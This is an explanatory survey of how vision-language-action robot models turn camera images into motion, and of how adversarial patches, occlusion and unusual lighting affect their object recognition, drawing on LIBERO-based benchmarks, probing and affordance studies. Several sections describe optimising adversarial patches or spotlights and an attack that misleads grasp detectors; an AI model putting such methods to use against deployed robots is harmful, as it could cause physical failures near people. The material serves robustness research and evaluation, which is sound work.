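# How adversarial patches, occlusion and unusual lighting affect object recognition in vision-language-action models

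## How a vision-language-action model turns camera images into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks under human control. The result is a policy, the robotics term for any rule that chooses a robot's next action from what it observes. The policy does not need to name the bowl or draw a box around it, and the bowl's pixels matter only insofar as they affect where the hand goes. Visual mistakes are therefore harder to identify than in an image classifier, which outputs a label that anyone can check.

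Several kinds of visual disturbance can cause such mistakes. An adversarial patch is a confined region of the image, such as a printed sticker on the table, with a pattern optimised to make the model fail. Occlusion means that another object hides part of the target. Unusual lighting differs from the lighting in the training recordings, for example because it is dimmer, coloured or from a different direction. How much harm each does depends on how the model processes an image and on how soon the next image arrives.

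### From pixels to seven numbers

OpenVLA is a convenient example because its design is simple and its weights are public. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a network of about seven billion parameters trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. The model takes a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into small squares. Two pretrained vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, turn each square into a list of numbers. DINOv2 contributes spatial detail, and SigLIP contributes meaning, roughly what kind of thing the square belongs to. Each camera view yields 256 of these lists, as Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. The squares therefore form a 16 by 16 grid, each 14 pixels wide, so a bowl 42 pixels across spans only three squares in each direction.

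A small network called the projector then converts the lists into tokens, the format in which a language model takes in words. The language model, Llama 2, receives the image tokens and the words of the instruction as one sequence. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole chain as one formula:

$$\mathbf{y} = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(\mathbf{x})),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big)$$

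Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $f_{\text{v}}$ the vision encoder, $f_{\text{prj}}$ the projector, $\text{tok}(c)$ the instruction split into tokens, $f_{\text{llm}}$ the language model and $f_{\text{act}}$ the action head, which produces the movement $\mathbf{y}$. In OpenVLA, the movement is seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

A vision-language-action model computes motion from camera images without a step that lists the objects in the scene. Its image encoder and language model both use attention, an operation that lets each token draw information from others. A pattern in a corner of the table can therefore change the numbers the network computes for a bowl elsewhere in the image.

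### Three common action heads

OpenVLA uses discrete tokens. For each of the seven numbers, it divides the range of values in the training data into 256 bins, leaving out the most extreme one percent at either end. The model outputs each bin as it would a word, one after another. This is slow, at about six actions per second on a consumer graphics card.

Kim and colleagues rebuilt OpenVLA as OpenVLA-OFT, which uses direct regression instead of bins. A small extra network outputs the action values themselves, and training minimises their average absolute distance from the demonstrated values. The model predicts actions for eight time steps in a single pass, and the robot executes this sequence, called an action chunk, before the model processes another image. Together these changes increased the rate of action generation 26-fold.

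Flow matching generates movement less directly, by turning random noise into actions step by step. *π0* (2024) introduced π0, a model that does this with a separate, smaller network called the action expert. The action expert starts with a chunk of random noise and uses the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles to compute the direction in which to shift it. After ten such shifts, the noise has become a usable movement. For training, the designers blend a demonstrated chunk $\mathbf{A}$ with noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, $\tau\mathbf{A} + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Because the starting noise is random, the same image can lead to slightly different movements.

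SmolVLA and π0.5 also recur in the experiments and share this head. SmolVLA is a small model meant for cheap hardware, and it keeps only 64 visual tokens per frame, a quarter of OpenVLA's number (*SmolVLA*, 2025). According to *π0.5* (2025), π0's successor first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then works from that subtask instead of the original command. An error in the subtask therefore carries over into the motion, and a person can read this error, which is unusual for a VLA.

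Vision-language-action models use several kinds of action head. *KerColle* (2026), a paper on running these models faster, calls flow matching the dominant one, but only two of the seven public models that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *LIBERO-MOR* use it (π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7). The others include a regression model (OpenVLA-OFT), a model built on diffusion, which is closely related to flow matching (CogACT), and a model that fills in masked action tokens block by block (TBD-VLA). An attack or weakness found with one kind of head may not appear with another, even when the vision encoders are similar.

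A world action model also predicts how the scene will change and uses the prediction to choose its action. In *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026), for instance, the action expert receives visual tokens of the present scene and predicted tokens for a later moment.

### Why the next image matters

Once the arm has executed its chunk of actions, the cameras take new images and the model predicts the next chunk. Engineers call this a closed loop because the robot's movement changes the model's next input. Within a chunk the loop is open, so the arm does not respond to new camera input. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT executes eight actions between images. π0 predicts 50 actions but executes only the first 25 on its faster robots, where the model runs every 0.5 seconds, and the first 16 on its slower robots, where it runs every 0.8 seconds.

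The age of the image a robot acts on also depends on how the software schedules the work. SmolVLA can finish a chunk before it processes a new image, which leaves the robot idle during the calculation, or it can request the next chunk while the current one is still running. *SmolVLA* describes the second mode as more responsive because the model processes images more often. *E-VLA* (2026), which uses SmolVLA as its base for work in dark and blurred scenes, notes that this mode also lengthens the delay between taking an image and acting on it. Which effect matters more will depend on how fast the scene changes.

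Suppose a shadow shifts the apparent edge of the bowl and the hand comes down two centimetres to one side. The next image shows the hand in a place where the human demonstrators seldom had it, so the policy has little training data to go on and its next action is likely to be worse. A small visual error can grow in this way into a failed task with no further disturbance. When Kim and colleagues made OpenVLA predict its actions in parallel and in chunks, its average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, rose from 76.5 to 90.2 percent, and on the longest tasks from 53.7 to 86.5 percent. They suspect that part of the gain came from reducing such compounding errors, since the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. The result suggests that looking more often does not always help, but these scenes were undisturbed, and a chunk computed from one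 bad image commits the arm to all of its actions.

The loop can also repair errors, because each new image gives the policy a chance to correct itself. In tests on a real two-armed robot, the same authors saw π0 miss a green pepper and then try the grasp again, often successfully. Another model, RDT-1B, sometimes missed the bowl it was meant to fill and still poured the ingredients into empty space. The authors think it relied too much on the robot's joint positions and too little on the cameras.

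*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives a single image at each time step and no earlier ones. If an object disappears behind a box, such a model has no stored record of where it was.

### The two cameras

Many robots use at least two cameras. A third-person camera is fixed and shows the whole scene, while a wrist camera sits near the gripper and moves with it. At the start of a task the wrist camera may show only empty table, but just before the grasp it shows the target at close range. So the robot relies mainly on the third-person view to choose which object to approach, and can use the wrist view to correct the last few centimetres. A disturbance that ruins one view may leave the other intact, but if the arm has already set off towards the wrong object, the wrist camera will also move towards that object.

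Extra camera views can lead a policy to rely on accidental patterns in the images rather than on the instruction, as Kim and colleagues found with their three-camera robot. They countered this with FiLM, which mixes the instruction into the visual features. Without FiLM, the arm approached the object named in the command in 33 percent of trials, the rate expected from choosing at random among three objects.

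### LIBERO and how a simulator judges success

Most experiments on these disturbances run in simulation, and most of those build on LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created *LIBERO* to study robots that learn one task after another. It contains 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. Work on VLAs mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each. The table shows what varies between tasks in each suite and the success rates, in percent, that Kim and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT in undisturbed scenes.

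| Suite | What changes between tasks | Third-person camera only | With wrist camera and joint readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | where the bowl to be moved stands | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Object | which object the arm must pick up and place | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Goal | what to do with a fixed set of objects | 96.2 | 97.9 |
| Long (LIBERO-10) | objects, layout and goal, over many steps | 90.7 | 94.5 |

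The wrist camera and the joint readings were added at the same time, so the gain cannot be attributed to the camera alone. The gain is largest on long tasks, where a mistake has the most time to affect later actions.

The simulator determines success without using the camera images. Each task has a goal written as a logical statement about the scene, and the run ends as soon as every part of the statement is true. For "put the bowl on the plate", the statement amounts to On(bowl, plate). For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the task file requires both that the drawer is open and that the bowl is in it. RoboVerse, a simulation platform that reproduces these checks, defines "on" to mean that one object is above the other, touches it and lines up with it horizontally, and "in" to mean that the object lies within an invisible box.

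This arrangement suits robustness tests because an experimenter can darken the scene or hide half of the bowl without changing the goal. Chen and colleagues, for example, add occlusion, brightness changes and shadows but keep the same goal and success check. However, the check records only the final state, so a run scores zero whether the arm carries off the wrong bowl, drops the right one or exceeds the time limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 600 steps and Chen and colleagues at 220.

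*Chain of World* (2026) describes LIBERO-Object as a suite about object recognition, which is a fair account of what varies between its tasks. But its scores are completion rates, which do not show whether a policy recognised the object, in the sense of acting on the one the instruction named. A policy may also complete much of a task without examining the target closely. In the example file that Liu and colleagues print for the drawer task, the bowl always starts within a square about five centimetres wide, so a hand that moves to the usual spot will end up near it. In LIBERO-Spatial, each scene contains two identical bowls that can be told apart only by their surroundings, so hiding a neighbouring object could send the arm to the wrong bowl even while the right one is in full view.

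### What each disturbance does to the evidence

An adversarial patch adds visual evidence that an attacker chose because it harms the policy's performance. Occlusion removes evidence. If a cereal box blocks the handle of a mug, the image squares that showed the handle now show the box, and the policy must act on the part of the mug that is still visible. A lighting change leaves the object in view but alters its appearance, often along with the rest of the image. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* lists intensity, direction, colour and shadows as the properties that a lighting change can vary in LIBERO-Plus, a widely used extension of LIBERO.

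To handle an adversarial patch, a robust policy would have to ignore a striking part of the image. With occlusion, it would have to infer the hidden part of the object or move to a better view. Under unusual lighting, it would have to recognise the object despite changes in its colours and edges.

The categories overlap. Lu and colleagues describe the pasting of a patch by the formula

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{M})\odot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{M}\odot\mathcal{R}(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

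where the mask $\mathbf{M}$ is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\mathcal{R}(\boldsymbol{\delta})$ is the patch as it appears after rotation and skewing. The first term deletes whatever lay under the patch. A patch that lands on the bowl is therefore also an occluder, and only a comparison with a plain sticker of the same size and position can separate the harm done by the pattern from the harm done by the covering.

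An attacker can also use light, by searching for the position, colour and brightness of a spotlight that make a policy fail, just as they would optimise a patch. Failure under such a spotlight is little evidence of how the policy would perform in an ordinary dim kitchen. A shadow can hide a dark object almost as well as a box blocking the camera's view.

The effect of a disturbance also depends on whether the experimenter changes the camera image or the simulated scene. Chen and colleagues separate the two, and their occlusion test changes the image. A rectangle drawn on the image only hides pixels. A real box in front of the bowl looks different from each camera and may drop out of the wrist view as the hand passes it. It can also block the arm, so a policy that locates the bowl correctly may still fail by knocking the box over.

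## What it means for a robot policy to recognise an object or how to handle it

A vision-language-action model outputs movements, not labels, so an observer must infer recognition from what the arm does or from the numbers inside the network. "Recognise" also needs a more exact meaning, because a robot handling objects can fail in several different ways.

Object identification means acting on the object the instruction names. Localisation means moving the hand to that object's position in the current scene. Affordance recognition means acting on the right part of the object in the right way, given its shape and the task, such as grasping a mug by its handle or pushing a button. Motor execution means following the path, closing the fingers at the right moment and keeping hold of the object.

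The psychologist James Gibson coined the term affordance for the actions an environment makes possible for a particular animal. An affordance depends on the actor as well as the object, so a handle that suits a human finger may be useless to a bulky gripper. Robotics researchers have since split the idea into narrower tasks, which Apicella, Xompero and Cavallaro (2026), in *Reproducible Multimodal Affordance Prediction*, distinguish by what the system outputs. Some systems list the actions an object permits, some mark the image region where an action can take place, and some predict the pose of the hand, but a VLA outputs none of these separately.

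### A missed mug handle

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the mug by the handle", and the gripper closes on empty air two centimetres to one side of the handle. The success check records a failure. At least four explanations fit, and each implies a different result when the experimenter changes the scene and reruns the task.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Observation that would support it |
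|---|---|---|
| Identification | The hand was heading for another object, such as a jug beside the mug | The hand follows the jug when the jug moves, and moving the mug makes no difference |
| Localisation | The hand was heading for the mug but to the wrong place | The hand follows the mug around the table but misses it by a similar distance each time |
| Affordance recognition | The hand found the mug but did not aim for the handle | When the mug turns on the spot, the hand goes to the same place as before instead of following the handle |
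| Motor execution | The aim was right but the movement failed | The path that the policy outputs leads to the handle, but the arm lags behind it or knocks the mug away |

One failed run is not enough to tell them apart, because every test in the table compares several runs. A policy may also have memorised where the mug stood during training and send the hand there whatever the camera shows. This looks like good recognition until the mug is moved, and then it looks like poor localisation.

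Experimenters have several ways to tell these cases apart. They can count grasps of the wrong object separately from failed grasps, swap or delete the instruction, move or remove the target, or take the colour out of the images to see whether a policy distinguishes objects by hue. They can also train a small read-out on the network's internal layers to test what information those layers contain, without relying on the arm's movements.

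### Separating the choice of object from the grasp

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, designed a simulated task in which only the choice of target varies. Five household objects lie on a table, the instruction names one of them, and the arm has to grasp it. The researchers scored 100 runs per condition on three measures. "Success" means the hand holds the named object at the end, "grasped anything" means it held some object at some point, and "reached" means it finished within five centimetres of the named object.

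They also varied how far the objects could shift between runs, and retrained the policies for each setting. In the easiest setting, each object stays within its own 4 by 6 centimetre area, close to the variation in LIBERO. In the hardest, it can lie anywhere in a 35 by 50 centimetre workspace. All figures are percentages.

| Policy and placement | Success | Grasped anything | Reached named object |
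|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, areas of 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, areas of 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA, areas of 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, whole workspace | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5, areas of 12 × 16 cm | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5, whole workspace | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| SmolVLA, familiar object–area pairs | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, new object–area pairs | 0 | 31 | 2 |

With areas of 8 by 12 centimetres, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 percent of runs. Its hand finished near the named object in 93 percent of runs but grasped something in only 48 percent. Most of the failures to grasp happened in the last few centimetres, which suggests imprecise localisation or poor execution rather than a wrong choice of object, a distinction the success rate alone does not show.

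The last two rows test identification more directly. During training, each object appeared in three of five areas, and the experimenters then placed it in one of the other two. Training had covered every object and every area, but not that combination. Success fell from 44 percent to zero. The hand still grasped something in 31 percent of runs, but it finished near the right object in only 2 percent, so it almost always grasped a wrong one.

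For the familiar pairs, however, SmolVLA must have used the images to find which area held the named object. Each object could lie in any of three areas, and the hand reached it every time, which a policy that had stored one position per instruction could not do. This skill did not extend to areas where SmolVLA had never seen the object.

When objects could lie anywhere, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no meaningful difference to SmolVLA and gave π0.5 small gains. The π0.5 results are harder to interpret because its 10 percent success rate in a fairly orderly scene suggests that it adapted badly to this training set-up in general. Emukpere and colleagues mostly used default settings and tried only a few others.

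### Moving the target and changing the instruction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest tests of this kind in *LIBERO-Plus*, using ten models and model variants on disturbed versions of the LIBERO tasks. In one set of runs, they disturbed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects from a collection of 416. In the other, they shifted and turned the target itself but preserved any relation mentioned in the instruction, such as a bowl's place next to the cookie box.

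The added objects only slightly lowered the success rates of π0, π0-FAST (a variant that outputs actions as tokens), RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target lowered them considerably. Across both kinds of layout change, π0 fell from 94.2 to 70.4 percent, OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1 to 77.1 percent and UniVLA from 95.2 to 34.3 percent. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised positions and have not learned what the objects are.

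Their own examples of failure are more varied than this conclusion suggests. In one, the hand goes to a nearby object instead of the target plate, which is a failure of identification. In another, the arm doesn't rotate far enough to get past an added object and collides with it, which is a failure of movement. In a third, the target has moved and the hand goes to the wrong spot. All three count simply as failures under a changed layout.

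The same team also tested OpenVLA-OFT with a blank instruction, and it completed the tasks of the Object suite about as often as with the real one. This would make sense if each arrangement of groceries occurred with only one command in training, because the policy could then infer the task from the arrangement alone.

They then changed the instruction and the success check to refer to a different object in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero. In almost all the recorded runs, the arm carried out the old task. When told to fetch the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket. Localisation and execution evidently worked, since the arm moved the soup without trouble. The policy failed at identification, even in clear light with nothing hidden, because the instruction had so little influence on which object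 it chose.

The scores that Fei and colleagues report for reworded instructions do not support their claim that the models tend to ignore language completely. In LIBERO-Goal all tasks share a fixed set of objects, so the policy cannot identify the task from the image alone. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0 percent of runs on the Object suite but only 53.2 percent on the Goal suite. The wording therefore affected its actions when the scene did not determine the task. It remains odd that blank instructions markedly reduced performance only on the Long suite and not on Goal as well.

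*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues more strongly that policies rely on memorisation. It tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task, after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. It reports that scores above 90 percent can fall to zero.

In several of their demonstrations, the robot arm's task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty place where the bottle usually stood. When they typed "xxx" instead of an instruction, the arm followed nearly the same path as before and fetched the dressing. These are single illustrated cases, but the empty grasp is informative because no visible object could have guided the gripper to that spot.

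They also measured how far the target could move before the policies failed. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 continued to succeed in some runs up to about 0.4. On the Goal suite with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of runs and the other two in none.

### Position memory or recognition?

Moving objects greatly reduces success in both benchmarks, but by different amounts. π0 kept a success rate of about 70 percent under the layout changes of *LIBERO-Plus* and scored zero on the Goal suite under the position changes of *LIBERO-PRO*. Part of the gap arises because the *LIBERO-Plus* figure combines displaced targets with added objects, which do little harm. The size of the displacement probably matters too. If the units in *LIBERO-PRO* are metres, as is usual in such simulators, a shift of 0.2 is 20 centimetres,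 several times the width of the area in which LIBERO normally places an object. A policy that tolerates smaller shifts is not replaying a fixed movement, although Zhou and colleagues also describe cases in which the hand still moved towards the old position after even a small shift.

When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera input with black frames, success fell nearly to zero. A policy that had memorised whole movements could have carried on without images, so these policies depend on what the cameras show. They seem to use the images mostly for the arrangement of the scene, along with enough detail to steer the hand near familiar places.

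LIBERO's demonstrations help explain this behaviour. They rarely require a policy to find an object in an unfamiliar place, so a policy can learn to reach for a fixed place in each scene without making errors that training would correct. But this is not the full explanation, because SmolVLA failed with fully random positions even after 100,000 demonstrations that did require a search. It is fair to say that the models tested so far have a "strong positional bias", but "memorisation instead of recognition" is an overstatement, because π0.5 coped with some displacements and SmolVLA found objects across three different areas.

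Positional bias affects how to interpret any test with patches, occluders or odd lighting. If a policy barely uses the target's appearance, hiding half the target may do little harm, and a high success rate will wrongly look like robust recognition.

### Reading the internal layers

Behaviour shows only how a policy uses its information, so experimenters use a linear probe to test what information it has. They freeze the network, record the numbers in one of its layers, and train a simple weighted sum of those numbers to predict a property such as the target's shape. If the prediction succeeds, the layer must contain information about that property in an accessible form.

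In *Mind-VLA*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLA of 345 million parameters to predict actions and also to reproduce features of the object named in the instruction, as seen from three standard sides. They then used probes to try to recover a description of that object's geometry from the network. To keep the probe from just learning a list of objects, they trained it each time on nine of ten objects and tested it on the one left out.

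For Mind-VLA, the recovered description matched the true one with a similarity of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. A plain VLA and the model that Mind-VLA builds on reached only 0.3–0.4. Ding and colleagues also found that the recovered description was closer to the named object than to any of the other nine in 29 percent of cases, against 10 percent by chance. When they removed the object's name from the instruction, the similarity fell to 0.41–0.45 and the share of correct matches fell to 2–4 percent.

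So the instruction changes what the network encodes about the scene, which is evidence against the view that VLAs work from the arrangement alone. However, this model was trained for exactly this purpose, and even here the probe picked the wrong object in 71 percent of cases. Chance may be a somewhat strict baseline, because a probe that was not trained on the missing object will tend to output something close to one of its nine training objects. That would explain why the hit rate without the name is below 10 percent instead of at it.

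A successful probe also does not prove that the action head uses the information, though success rates offer some evidence that it does. On LIBERO-Object, alignment with features of the named object instead of the whole scene raised success from 92.5 to 97.5 percent, and a similar comparison on a real robot showed a larger gain when an occluder hid part of the target. Ding and colleagues counted a grasp of the wrong object as a failure in the real-robot trials but do not report how many there were, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from better identification.

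### What is known about affordances

No published study appears to score affordance recognition in VLAs separately, by comparing the part of the object the gripper took with the part the task called for. Success rates do not measure this difference, because a robot that lifts a mug by the rim can still put it on the plate. The available evidence comes from related systems: vision-language models that answer questions about objects, networks that mark usable regions, and grasp detectors.

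Vision-language models are relevant because most VLAs start from one. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) showed eight of these models images of 19 objects with moving parts, such as cameras, drawers and refrigerators, and asked what motion a robot should apply. "Push" was the right answer for eight of the objects, but the models gave it in only one of 64 cases because they described a different part. When asked about a camera, for example, they explained how to pick it up instead of how to press its button. When Sattigeri named the part in the question, every model's accuracy rose, and the range across models went from 16–47 percent to 68–95 percent.

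The models could thus match a part to its usual action but often did not choose the part being tested. The question partly explains this, since picking up a camera is a sensible thing for a robot to do. But an instruction such as "pick up the mug" also leaves the part unstated, so a VLA has to infer it too. The study covers few objects, and answering in text about a rendered image is quite different from grasping an object.

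Sattigeri also describes a measurement error that applies to robot tests. One score counted an answer as correct if the model pointed close enough to the right spot. Always answering "the centre of the image" scored 93 percent on photographs, because the datasets place their objects near the centre. LIBERO's nearly fixed object positions create the same risk. Models do even worse when they must name all of an object's affordances, meaning everything it permits. *PAC Bench* (2025), which covers 115 classes of object, reports scores near zero for almost all models on this task.

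Networks that mark usable regions allow a more exact score, usually intersection over union, which *VLAff* (2026) describes as the overlap between the predicted and true regions. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A mug with its handle behind a box would be an obvious test case, but Apicella and colleagues compared the available affordance datasets and found none collected to benchmark methods under varied lighting, clutter or occlusion by hands. Most of the datasets show a single unobstructed object on a flat surface under constant light, although some include occluded objects.

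The tests that come closest to occlusion use point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. *GEAL* (2024) introduced benchmarks that add, delete or rotate points, and *HAMMER* (2026) applies the same disturbances at five levels of severity to 23 categories of object. Deleting a cluster of points resembles hiding part of the object, but *HAMMER* leaves the accompanying photograph intact, and a photograph is the only view of an object that a VLA such as OpenVLA receives. None of these tests includes a disturbance comparable to dim or coloured light.

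*O³Afford* (2025) hides up to half of an object's point cloud, but supports its claim of robustness with pictures of selected examples rather than scores. In a separate comparison in the same paper, without occlusion, removing the features from DINOv2, one of OpenVLA's two vision encoders, lowered the overlap score from 26.2 to 6.6. That encoder evidently carries much of the information about usable parts, so a disturbance that corrupts its output could affect which part a VLA chooses, but no one seems to have measured this. *AffordAny* (2026) lists heavily occluded parts among the hard cases for its own method, along with thin, reflective and transparent ones, but gives no figures.

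The clearest evidence that a visual pattern can change where a robot grasps comes from grasp detectors. These networks receive no instruction. They score each point of an image by how well a grasp there would work, and the robot attempts the grasp with the highest score. *AdvGrasp* (2025) describes a 2024 attack in which Alharthi and Brandão misled such a network by changing the brightness of one pixel or placing a barely visible sphere in the scene.

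Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, used the same weakness to protect people. They optimised a patch that receives high grasp scores and so lowers the relative scores of objects around it. When a human hand appears, their software pastes the patch over it in the colour and depth images and sets the scores on the hand to zero. The robot then tends to choose objects further from the hand. In tests on a real arm, a person moved a hand close to the target, withdrew it and moved it close again. The arm turned away, came back and turned away again in 23 of 25 attempts, and in 21 of 25 when the software did not adapt the patch to the shape of the hand.

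A pattern can therefore redirect a grasp even when it does not cover the object. It is unclear how much of the effect the pattern itself caused, because Xie and colleagues report no robot trials with a plain patch of the same shape. Their detectors also choose among all graspable points in view, so the experiment mainly shows that the robot can be made to grasp a different object, rather than a different part of the same object. It provides little evidence about whether a VLA under attack would grasp the right mug by the wrong side.

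A direct test would be fairly easy in simulation. The physics engine already computes which surfaces touch, so an experimenter could mark the handle on the mug's 3D model, record where the fingers first make contact, and compare how often that is on the handle with and without the disturbance.

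## How robustness is defined and tested

An experimenter who calls a policy robust has to state which disturbances count and whether the score measures performance under a typical disturbance or the most harmful one. The same policy can be robust by one score and not by the other.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Let $S(\pi,\delta)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ completes its task under a disturbance $\delta$, averaged over tasks and starting positions. Average-case robustness is the expected value of this probability when the disturbances come from some distribution $D$:

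$$R_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}\big[S(\pi,\delta)\big]$$

Worst-case robustness is the lowest value that the probability takes anywhere in a set $\Delta$ of allowed disturbances:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\delta\in\Delta} S(\pi,\delta)$$

Suppose a lamp can stand in 20 equally likely positions. Policy A always succeeds with the lamp in 19 of them and always fails in the twentieth, where a shadow falls across the mug's handle. Policy B succeeds in 80 percent of runs at every position.

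| Policy | Success, 19 positions | Success, twentieth position | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Robot A is better if the lamp moves at random, but robot B is better if the lamp is controlled by someone who wants the robot to fail, because that person will always choose the twentieth position, where A does worse than B.

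Each number also depends on a choice the experimenter makes. A distribution $D$ with many dim scenes gives a different average from one with few. Enlarging the set $\Delta$ never raises the worst-case score, and an attacker who may cover the whole camera image reduces nearly every policy's score to zero. Tests of adversarial patches therefore limit the patch's size and position.

It also matters whether the attacker must commit to one disturbance in advance. A sticker that someone prints once has to work for every position of the objects. An attacker who can see the scene $s$ first and then pick a disturbance for it does at least as much harm:

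$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} S(\pi,\delta,s)\Big] \le \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[S(\pi,\delta,s)\big]$$

Experimenters can estimate a policy's average success rate by testing it under randomly chosen disturbances, but finding the worst case requires a search, such as optimising a patch or a spotlight. If the search finds a pattern that cuts the success rate to 10 percent, the true worst-case rate is 10 percent or lower, apart from sampling error. If it finds nothing harmful, the policy may be robust or the search may have been too weak.

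Most benchmarks estimate averages, but their detailed tables also give a rough idea of the worst case. In LIBERO-MOR, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 has the highest average success rate of seven models under disturbance, 62.68 percent, but it failed in all 200 runs under the strongest defocus blur. GR00T-N1.7 averages 57.38 percent, and its lowest score is 16.5 percent, when strong noise corrupted the reported position of the robot's hand. Someone choosing between the two would need to know how likely the camera is to be badly out of focus.

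### Success rates, drops and ratios

The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task. To measure the effect of a disturbance, an experimenter compares the rate with it, $\mathrm{SR}_{\text{pert}}$, to the rate without it, $\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}$, in one of two ways:

$$\Delta\mathrm{SR} = \mathrm{SR}_{\text{pert}} - \mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \mathrm{RR} = \frac{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{SR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

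$\Delta\mathrm{SR}$ is the change in success rate in percentage points, and relative robustness (RR) is the success rate in disturbed runs divided by the rate in undisturbed runs. In LIBERO-MOR, GR00T-N1.7 completed 95.00 percent of the undisturbed runs and 57.38 percent of the disturbed ones, so its success rate dropped by 37.62 points and its RR is 57.38 / 95.00, or 60.4 percent.

The two measures can rank models differently. UniVLA fell from 79.00 to 39.68 percent, a drop of 39.32 points, and AVA-VLA fell from 95.00 to 49.67 percent, a drop of 45.33. UniVLA lost fewer points, but AVA-VLA kept a larger share of its original success (52.3 against 50.2 percent). A weak policy has fewer points to lose, so the drop makes it look better than it is. The ratio can also make a weak policy look better than it is, since one that succeeds in 10 percent of runs with or without a disturbance has a relative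 robustness of 100 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both absolute success rates alongside the ratio.

Neither measure shows how the robot's movement changed. Trajectory error does this by comparing the path of the hand with and without the disturbance. If $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the position of the hand at time step $t$ and both runs last $T$ steps, the average error is

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \mathbf{p}_t^{\text{pert}} - \mathbf{p}_t^{\text{clean}} \big\rVert$$

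A two-centimetre trajectory error can ruin a grasp on a handle, while a ten-centimetre error may only mean that the arm took another route to the same mug. The path of a model such as π0 varies even between undisturbed runs, so an experimenter has to measure that variation before attributing any error to a patch. Trajectory error can reveal a disturbance that changes the path without causing failure, but the experimenter also needs the objects' positions to tell whether the hand was heading for the wrong one.

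### How many trials a claim needs

Robot trials are slow, and many real-robot results rest on a few dozen runs or fewer. Suppose that a policy succeeds in 27 of 40 trials, which is 67.5 percent. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with such a count. With $\hat{p}$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

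$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 27 successes in 40 trials, the interval is centred on 66.0 percent with a half-width of 13.9 points, so it runs from about 52 to 80 percent. A second policy with 31 successes in 40 trials would have a success rate ten points higher, but the two intervals would overlap heavily. LIBERO-MOR has 200 runs for each model at each strength of each disturbance, which still leaves an uncertainty of about seven points either way for a rate near 60 percent. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and equally hard, which is only roughly true when they repeat the same few tasks.

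Experimenters can get more out of the same number of runs by pairing them. Both policies, or the same policy with and without a disturbance, start from identical scenes, and the analysis looks only at the scenes where the outcomes differ. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, use a test of this kind. For a single task with $S$ starting scenes it reduces to

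$$Z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\frac{S}{S-1}\left(s - \frac{d^2}{S}\right)}}$$

where $s$ is the number of scenes on which the outcomes differ and $d$ is the number that the second policy won minus the number it lost. Take 200 scenes, on which one policy succeeds 120 times and another 130 times. If the better policy succeeded everywhere the other did and in ten more scenes, $Z$ is 3.2, far above the usual threshold of 1.64. If it won 50 scenes and lost 40, $Z$ is only 1.05 and the advantage could easily be luck. The published averages would be identical in the two cases.

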